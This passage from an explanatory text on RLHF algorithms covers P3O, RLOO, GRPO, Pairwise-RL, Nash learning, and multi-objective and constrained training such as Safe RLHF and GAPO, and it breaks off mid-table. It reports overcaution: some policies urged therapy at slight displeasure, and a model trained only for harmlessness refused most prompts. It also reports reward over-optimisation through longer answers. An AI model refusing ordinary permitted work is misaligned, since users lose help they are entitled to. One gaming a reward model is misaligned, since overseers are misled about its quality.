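Wu and colleagues believe this contributes to PPO's instability. Their experiments compare whole algorithms, so they don't show how large the contribution is.

### An update built from score differences

The policy gradient allows us to subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. PPO subtracts a learned prediction. Pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, samples a second answer to the same prompt and subtracts its score:

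$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1)\Big]$$

The prompt $x$ is left out to keep the formula short, and $r$ can include the KL penalty. The two answers come from the same policy, so we can swap their labels without changing the average. Taking the mean of both versions gives

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big]$$

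In the example, the better answer scores one point higher than the other. The update therefore raises its probability relative to the other answer's with a weight of ½, whether the scores are 1.2 and 0.2 or 6.2 and 5.2. The method has no value model that would need to adjust if both scores shifted.

To take several steps on one batch, P3O multiplies this expression by each answer's ratio of current to old probability, then clips as PPO does. Wu and colleagues tried clipping the two ratios separately and clipping the relative probability of the two answers jointly. Joint clipping gave more stable results.

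DPO's gradient has the same direction as P3O's but a different weight. For the earlier pairs, P3O's weight is 0.05 when the scores are 4.8 and 4.7, and 3.9 when they are 4.8 and −3. Online DPO gives both pairs the same weight if the policy's log-ratios are the same.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model, and on dialogue with models of 1 and 6 billion parameters. They used the same type of 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout and measured the reward each algorithm gained at a given KL divergence from the SFT model. On summaries, P3O with joint clipping reached nearly the same maximum reward as the other methods while staying closer to the SFT model. Online DPO needed a 25% higher divergence for the same reward. On dialogue, P3O did better than PPO and online DPO at both model sizes.

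GPT-4 preferred P3O's dialogue answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the SFT model's 69.3%. It preferred online DPO's answers to P3O's 45.4% of the time, although the reward model scored DPO's answer higher in 49.5% of cases. This difference fits over-optimisation, since DPO had moved much further from the SFT model. The evidence for P3O is promising but limited, because it comes from the algorithm's developers, who used models from 2023 or earlier and a PPO baseline from a public library. Well-tuned PPO can do much better than a basic setup.

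### RLOO and GRPO compare answers in a group

Two other algorithms extend the comparison to more than two answers. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) builds on REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992. For each of $k$ answers to a prompt, it subtracts the average reward of the other answers:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} (r_i - r_j)$$

An RLOO advantage is an average of pairwise score differences. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first answer beats the others by 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These differences average 0.67, which equals the first answer's reward of 1 minus the others' average reward of 0.33. With only two answers, RLOO's gradient is the same as P3O's before clipping.

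Leaving an answer out of its own baseline means the baseline doesn't depend on that answer. Lambert explains that this keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that RLOO needs less memory than PPO because it has no value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

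$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354.

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0 | −0.67 | −1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

(Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which gives 1.22 instead of 1.41.)

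Adding 5 to all four rewards changes neither column, so neither algorithm depends on the arbitrary level of the scores. Only RLOO's advantages depend on their scale. If the rewards were 0.51, 0.49, 0.5 and 0.5, the first answer's RLOO advantage would fall to 0.013, but its GRPO advantage would still be 1.41. GRPO can therefore learn from a reward model that separates the policy's answers only slightly, but it also amplifies differences that may be noise.

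With rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when eight are correct. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its advantages equal RLOO's times a constant. Lambert points out that omitting it has a drawback, because the policy may have the most to learn from a problem it solves only once in 16 attempts.

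RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. They also need several answers to each prompt, and if all the answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

GRPO keeps PPO's clip and usually puts the KL penalty in the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are equally bad, each token of the long one gets a tenth of the weight, so training discourages those tokens less.

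### Later variants change the clip, not the comparison

Two newer algorithms, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) and clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), keep GRPO's comparison within a group but limit the updates differently. They address the erratic ratios for individual tokens that can occur in very large models.

Suppose a three-token answer has a positive advantage and token ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8. With a clip range of 0.2, GRPO removes the first token's gradient. GSPO multiplies the three ratios and takes the cube root, which gives 1.03 for the whole answer, so every token keeps its gradient. CISPO also keeps every token in the update, but caps the first token's weight at 1.2.

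PPO's strict limit on rare tokens can also hold back a token that begins an important step of reasoning. Lambert writes that the newer algorithms were designed partly to avoid this, and that researchers have studied them less on small models.

### Do simpler algorithms match PPO?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF barely has the instability PPO was designed to control. PPO's designers wanted to reduce noise and prevent large updates in policies that started from random parameters. A language model that has gone through pretraining and SFT concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its gradients are less erratic.

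Their tests of PPO's separate parts support this. Reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss terms on average, and removing it either improved the results slightly or made no difference.

They then compared complete algorithms on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using base models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

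| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, with a moving average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a value model, λ = 1, no clip | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

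RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but the size of the gap on dialogue reflects this PPO baseline as much as it reflects RLOO. With Llama, PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers and 104.4 for DPO. Setting λ to 1 and removing the clip, while keeping a value model, raised the win rate from 32.0% to 52.3%. Most of PPO's deficit against REINFORCE on dialogue with Llama therefore came from how the researchers ran PPO, not from the value model.

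RLOO's further gains came from sampling more answers to each prompt, which takes extra time. Ahmadian and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the judge and did not study over-optimisation.

Comparing answers within a group does not protect against a reward model's mistakes. When Çağatan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 3.5% to 18.2%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 5.2% to 7.3%. Much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers, as often happens with PPO.

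On mathematics, however, the improved value model from Qi and colleagues helped PPO beat a method that compared 16 answers. A value model may be worth training when answers are long and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. For ordinary RLHF, the evidence suggests that RLOO can at least match a typical PPO setup, but it doesn't suggest that RLOO beats the best PPO setups.

### What laboratories use

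PPO is no longer the default for all reinforcement learning on language models. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, PPO dominated early RLHF, and GRPO became popular for reasoning after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Wolfe writes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that developers usually choose GRPO when a program can check the answers and PPO when the reward comes from human preferences, although either algorithm works with either reward.

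Published work shows several exceptions to this division. DeepSeek used GRPO for both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and R1's final training stage used both rule-based checks and reward models trained on human preferences. ByteDance, by contrast, continued to develop PPO with a value model for reasoning in *VAPO*. GSPO came from Alibaba's Qwen team and CISPO from MiniMax, both of which train very large models.

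In February 2026, Çağatan and colleagues still named PPO, GRPO and their variants as the dominant algorithms. Much of this work thus keeps PPO's clip but drops its value model. The KL penalty has also become less common, and many developers turn it off when training models to reason. This account leaves out companies that keep their methods secret.

### Pairwise-RL compares each answer with an anchor

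RLOO and GRPO compare scores, but their reward model still scores each answer separately. In Pairwise-RL, from Xu and colleagues at ByteDance, the reward model takes the policy's new answer $y$ together with a fixed anchor answer $y^*$ to the same prompt. The model is asked whether one answer is better than the other, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" give the chance that the new answer wins. PPO then maximises this win probability minus a KL penalty.

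A model that reads two answers can favour one because of its position. Xu and colleagues put every training pair into the same batch in both orders and added a small penalty for inconsistent verdicts. When scoring the policy's answers, they also average the two orders:

$$r(y \mid x, y^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{yes} \mid y \text{ better than } y^*) + P(\text{no} \mid y^* \text{ better than } y)\Big)$$

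Suppose the two answers are identical but the model says "yes" with probability 0.6. Swapping the answers leaves the input unchanged, so the model says "no" with probability 0.4 in the other order, and the average of the two probabilities is 0.5.

They trained this model on 261,760 human comparisons. On ByteDance's own test data, it picked the preferred answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a reward model that scores answers separately. On prompts from outside that data, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. The two models did about equally well on RewardBench, which is easier.

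To avoid the expense of paying people to write an ideal answer to every prompt, Xu and colleagues chose each anchor from $n$ answers sampled from the SFT model, using the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. Choosing from 30 answers gave the best trained policy, averaging 41.7 on internal tests, compared with 39.2 when the anchor was a single random answer. Choosing from 50 gave 41.2, probably because the highest scores become less reliable as $n$ grows.

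Surprisingly, using the worst of five answers as the anchor gave 40.1, better than using a random one. The researchers attribute this to consistency. If some anchors are excellent and others poor, a win probability of 0.5 means something different for each prompt, so its level is arbitrary, as it is with ordinary scores.

Pairwise-RL uses token-level PPO, so it needs a value model to predict the reward, which depends on the anchor. A reasonable answer might have a win probability of 0.2 against a strong anchor and 0.8 against a weak one. A value model given only the prompt and the answer so far can't predict which reward applies. Giving it the anchor too would provide information that the policy lacks, and Xu and colleagues worried that this would push the policy in the wrong direction.

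In theory, this is less of a concern because the anchor is fixed before the policy generates any output. A prediction that depends on the anchor is therefore still a valid baseline, and subtracting it does not change the average gradient.

The experiments support this. With a smaller model, a value model that took the anchor as input led to scores of 39.5 in reasoning, 36.4 in mathematics and 18.9 in coding. The researchers also trained a separate model to score single answers by imitating the pairwise verdicts, and used its scores to train a value model without the anchor. This alternative led to scores of 36.8, 34.0 and 15.8 in the same three areas. It did slightly better only in following instructions, at 38.4 compared with 38.0.

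The main test compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. Pairwise-RL averaged 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO. Results on public benchmarks were more mixed.

| Benchmark | PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with new rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
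| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

Pairwise-RL differs from the baseline in two ways: its reward model is more accurate, and its reward is relative to an anchor. Xu and colleagues could have separated these effects by also training a policy on the win probability implied by ordinary scores, $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y^*))$. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the gain came from giving the reward model both answers together.

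### A fixed anchor still gives one number per answer

The reward model in Pairwise-RL compares each answer to a prompt with a fixed anchor, so each answer gets a single win probability. PPO therefore looks for the same policy as it would if these probabilities were ordinary scores.

In the earlier cycle, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so which answer looks best depends on the anchor.

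| Anchor | Win probability of A | Win probability of B | Win probability of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |

The pairwise model can represent the whole cycle, but PPO receives only one row of this table. PPO then favours one answer, even though most people would prefer another.

### Preferences as a game

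The alternative is to let the opponent change. Munos and colleagues proposed this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and a pairwise preference model gives the probability that one answer is better. A policy's payoff is its average probability of winning:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

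The aim is to find a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. In practice, the objective also includes a KL penalty, which the next examples leave out.

Suppose the opponent gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the cycle above, the answers win against it with these probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(A) &= 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.4c\\
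P(B) &= 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.6c\\
P(C) &= 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.5c
\end{aligned}$$

At the equilibrium, none of these can exceed 0.5. Since $a + b + c = 1$, the first condition requires $b \le c$, the second $c \le a$ and the third $a \le b$. The three probabilities must be equal, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

Equal Bradley–Terry scores can lead to the same result if the reference model also gives the three answers equal probabilities. The methods give different results when the cycle is uneven. If A now beats B 90% of the time and the other two majorities stay at 60%, the average win rates are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, counting each answer as winning half the time against itself. A therefore gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a model trained by PPO with a small β would nearly always answer A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The same calculation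 as before gives an equilibrium of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, against which every answer wins exactly half the time.

The game can also give a different result from maximizing the score when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, where a majority preferred A to each of the other answers but B got the highest score, the equilibrium is always to answer A.

This is not always an improvement. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the equilibrium is to always give A, whatever the other 40% prefer. The game also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so its solution would still leave out the Pell Grant in the college adviser example.

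### Self-play in practice

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy competes with its latest version. But a policy that always responds to its current opponent may never converge. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A again. Averaging the policies over time can solve this, but keeping and averaging many large models is impractical.

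Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent that is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They proved that, with the KL penalty, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. The proof assumes exact updates, which aren't possible when training a language model. In their summarisation experiments, which used a larger language model to judge the summaries, adding a modest share of the reference model to the opponent gave better results than pure self-play.

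*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a simpler method that works in rounds. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a small pairwise preference model estimates each answer's average win rate against the others. Training then raises the log-probability of answers with win rates above 50% and lowers it for those below, in proportion to the distance from 50%. This resembles RLOO but uses win probabilities instead of score differences.

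Three rounds of this training raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval from 17.1% to 28.5%. The method also did better than iterative versions of DPO and IPO. These results show that self-play can train a good model, but they don't show that the gains came from representing cycles. The gains may also have come from training on fresh answers and on the size of each win rate, and the experiment did not measure how common cycles were in the data.

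Comparing every pair is expensive. A reward model reads four answers once each, while a pairwise model that checks both orders needs 12 readings. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model that avoids this by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest case, each answer is a point $(u, v)$ on a plane, and the log-odds that the first of two answers wins are

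$$s(y_1, y_2) = u_1 v_2 - v_1 u_2$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so there is no position bias. If A is at (0.684, 0), B at (−0.342, 0.592) and C at (−0.342, −0.592), then A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.405. That is the log-odds of a 60% majority, so the three points exactly reproduce the cycle of 60% majorities, which no set of single scores can do. The model needs to read each answer only once, and comparing them then takes only simple arithmetic.

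Even in self-play, each update needs a number for each answer. That number is the answer's average win rate against the current opponent, and it changes as the opponent changes.

| Method | What the update uses | Where there is a scalar |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Score minus a learned prediction | Reward model |
| DPO | Labels on pairs | Implicit reward in the policy's probabilities |
| P3O | Difference between two scores | Reward model |
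| RLOO | Average difference from the other scores | Reward model or checking program |
| GRPO | Difference from the group's average, divided by its spread | Reward model or checking program |
| Pairwise-RL | Win probability against a fixed anchor | One fixed win probability per answer |
| Nash learning and self-play | Win probability against a changing policy | Only within each step, since the number depends on the current opponent |

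## How is PPO trained on several objectives at once?

PPO needs one number per answer, but developers can choose at which stage to combine objectives. They can mix the human comparisons before training a single reward model, add up the scores of several reward models, or calculate an update for each objective and combine the updates. Developers usually use a weighted sum of scores, which can reach more trade-offs than critics often claim.

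### Helpfulness and harmlessness pull against each other

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with tasks such as editing a document and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer.

A reward model trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than random guessing on the other set. A model trained only on helpfulness favours complete instructions, so it chooses wrongly when a prompt asks how to commit a robbery. The strength of the conflict varies, though. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a model trained only on harmlessness performed at chance on ordinary prompts.

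Anthropic trained one reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A single model could learn both objectives, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers multiplied the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model may first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard. If so, a large model needs to compromise between the objectives only on prompts it can't classify.

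Even with good reward models, some early policies overemphasized harmlessness, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, so PPO had pushed harmlessness to the top of the range in the reward model's data while helpfulness still had room to improve. The data also contained few good replies to harmful requests, such as explanations of why a request is harmful, because crowdworkers had been picking the worst answer. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO partly solved the problem. The mix of prompts therefore affects the balance between objectives, even when the reward model stays the same.

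*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case, in which PPO receives only one of the two scores. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave harmless answers to 69% of the test prompts. Training for harmlessness alone raised this to 99.5%, but the model refused most prompts, and its average helpfulness score fell from 2.3 to −7.2. Training for helpfulness alone raised that score to 9.5 but cut the share of harmless answers to 39%.

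### One reward model per objective

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a separate reward model for each objective and gives PPO a weighted sum of their scores. With $K$ objectives, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weights $w_k$ are usually positive and add up to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, both total 0.5. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the full answer totals 1.4 and the refusal 0.2. With the weights reversed, the full answer totals −0.4 and the refusal 0.8.

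InstructGPT's developers would have needed new labels to change their trade-off. With MORLHF, developers can keep the labels and reward models and change only the weights, but they have to run PPO again for each new set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park trained one policy for each of eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 102 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor (*Which Preferences to Train On?*, 2026).

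### Equal weights can hide unequal influence

The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores does not matter in a weighted sum because it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, but the scale of the scores does matter. The gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other, so objectives on which labellers agree more tend to have larger gaps. If 90% of people agree on which answer is less harmful and 60% agree on which is more helpful, the gaps are ln 9 = 2.2 and ln 1.5 = 0.4. With equal weights, harmlessness then counts for more than five times as much as helpfulness. This may be sensible, but the developer did not choose it by setting both weights to 0.5.

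The problem is easier to see when programs calculate the rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The usual approach adds the two rewards and applies GRPO to the total. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately, adds the results, then rescales the sums across the whole batch.

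Suppose a batch contains only these four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Both wrong | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.41 |

With GRPO, correctness has almost all the influence because its range is six times as large, while GDPO gives the two objectives equal influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes the same fault in GRPO, where a reward with high variance can dominate the others regardless of the weights the developer intended.

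Liu and colleagues emphasise another fault that occurs even when all the rewards have the same range. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. With GDPO, earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one, before the final rescaling.

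The comparison used Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, trained five times with each method and tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was ahead by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO didn't solve the problem, because the smaller model then never learned the format.

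Like GRPO, GDPO can amplify noise. If all the answers to a harmless prompt score between 0.49 and 0.51 for harmlessness, these tiny differences count as much as the differences in helpfulness. The evidence for GDPO comes from rewards that programs check, not from human preferences, and from GRPO-type training instead of PPO with a value model. Still, other researchers have adopted it quickly. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

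### Why changing the weights may change nothing

Even when the rewards have comparable scales, their weights may not control the balance between objectives if one is much easier to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and violations clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

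It worked better to give a short answer the length reward, the easier of the two to earn, only if the answer was also correct. The results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, were as follows:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
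| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO produced a model that was more accurate than the original and much less wordy. An answer's total reward is still one number, but it is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length, because a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. The weight on length also had a more predictable effect after the conditional reward was introduced.

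### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

The common criticism, repeated by Li and colleagues, that weighted sums are "inherently limited in exploring Pareto-optimal solutions" applies to single answers but not to the average scores of all possible policies.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, A totals $w$, B totals $1-w$, and C totals 0.4. Either A or B always totals at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total, like the compromise in the earlier example.

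But PPO maximises an average over the policy's answers. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on each objective, which is better than C on both. Always answering C is therefore not on the Pareto front of policies, so a weighted sum that excludes it does not exclude a Pareto-optimal policy.

The same argument works for any number of answers. We can reach any point on the straight line between two policies' average scores by choosing between the policies at random and varying how often we choose each. The region of reachable averages is therefore convex. At every point on its front, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives weights for which no policy has a higher total than the one at that point. At the ends of the front, one of these weights may be zero.

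However, the weights don't pick out each point on the front. In the example, equal weights give A, B and every mixture of the two a total of 0.5. With any other weights, the best policy always gives A or always gives B. The KL penalty breaks the ties, but the policy can still change abruptly as the weights change. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability and β is 0.1, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the optimal probability of A from 42% to 79%. With β at InstructGPT's 0.02, the same change raises it from 50% to over 99.9%. A developer who trains policies at evenly spaced weights may therefore find that most of them are near the two ends of the front.

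The argument also assumes that the policy can mix its answers freely. A model that always writes its most probable token gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so it can't mix A and B. A small network or a short training run may also prevent the policy from reaching some mixtures. The set of reachable averages can then have a dent, and weighted sums will miss any part of the front inside it. Lee and colleagues accordingly claim only that positive weights lead to "supported" Pareto-optimal solutions, meaning those with the highest total for some set of weights. A developer could fill such a dent by keeping two finished models and choosing between them at random for each prompt.

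There can still be good reasons to want C every time. A person asking about a drug dose, for example, may prefer an answer that is fairly useful and fairly safe to a coin toss between a dangerous answer and a refusal. The earlier reward, $\min(r_1, r_2)$, fits this preference. It gives A and B zero and C 0.4, so PPO would learn to answer C without any change to the algorithm. Taking the minimum for each answer and then averaging gives the even mixture of A and B a reward of 0, but averaging first and then taking the minimum gives it 0.5, which is higher than C's 0.4.

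Unlike ranking by a weighted sum, ranking by the minimum depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward model. If the helpfulness model's scores were all one point higher, the answers would score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.4), and B would have the highest minimum. Developers who want to use the minimum with Bradley–Terry scores first have to decide what a score of zero means on each objective.

### Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm

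*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave harmlessness a meaningful zero by collecting safety labels as well as comparisons. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or financial crime. They then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the two made their judgements more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

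The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, in which a higher score means more harm. The cost model's loss has the usual Bradley–Terry term and an extra term for each answer that pushes the cost above zero if the answer is unsafe and below zero if it is safe. For example, a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer is unsafe, but 2.13 if it is safe.

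Safe RLHF then maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. To do this, it adjusts the weight on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. If $\mu$ is the multiplier, $\bar{C}$ the average cost of recent answers, $L$ the limit and $\eta$ a step size, the update is

$$\ln \mu_{\text{new}} = \ln \mu + \eta\,\mu\,(\bar{C} - L)$$

In the second round of training, the limit on average cost was −3, the multiplier $\mu$ started at 0.5 and the step size was 0.04. An average cost of −1, which is above the limit, would raise the multiplier to 0.52, while an average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.48. PPO subtracts $\mu$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides the result by $1+\mu$. At any moment, this is still a weighted sum, with two thirds of the weight on helpfulness when $\mu$ is 0.5.

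In the earlier example, the best policy mixed a risky answer with a safe one to keep harm at 1%, but no fixed deduction for harm made that mixture score higher than every other policy. A multiplier that rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls otherwise can push the policy towards the mixture from both sides, although the policy may swing back and forth.

The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Each round used new comparisons, and the last two added prompts from researchers who tried to make the latest model misbehave. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the standard formula, the final model would win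 about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains reflect the new data as well as the cost limit.

To test the effect of the limit, Dai and colleagues compared the first round of Safe RLHF with PPO on a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost, using seven weights on cost from 0.01 to 100. Low weights sacrificed harmlessness and high weights sacrificed helpfulness. The middle weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated Safe RLHF higher. In theory, if the multiplier settles, a fixed weight equal to its final value has the same best policy. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during a short run, or a good fixed weight may lie between the seven they tried.

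A model can meet a limit on average cost even if some of its answers are very harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average exactly zero. Li and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they applied Safe RLHF to their Mistral model. Before training, the model's average cost was −1.8, already below a limit of zero, even though 31% of its answers were harmful. Safe RLHF made it more helpful but left the share of harmful answers almost unchanged, at 32%. The researchers suspect that the weight on harmlessness fell too quickly because the model was already close to meeting the limit. A stricter limit, like the −3 used in the later rounds of the original Safe RLHF work, might have helped.

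### GAPO combines gradients instead of scores

A weighted sum can improve one objective at the expense of another at any step. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves all of them. It calculates a gradient for each objective and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length:

$$\min_{0 \le a \le 1} \big\| a\,g_1 + (1-a)\,g_2 \big\|^2$$

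Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients of (5, 0) for helpfulness and (−2, 1) for harmlessness. A small step along their plain average, (1.5, 0.5), improves helpfulness at a rate of 7.5 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 2.5. MGDA sets $a$ = 0.3, which gives the direction (0.1, 0.7) and improves both objectives at a rate of 0.5. If no direction improves both, the shortest average has length zero and training stops.

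Li and colleagues object that MGDA improves every objective at the same rate, even when one has little room to improve and another has a lot. One version of their method, gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), first divides each gradient by its length, so objectives with larger gradients improve faster. Another version divides by the square of the length. To save memory, GAPO calculates the weights from only the last layer's gradients.

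With two objectives, the first version, GAPO, just normalises the two gradients and averages them, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length always gives each a weight of one half. This is similar to normalising the rewards. Multiplying either reward by ten would not change the direction of the average.

The table shows average scores on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed.

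| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
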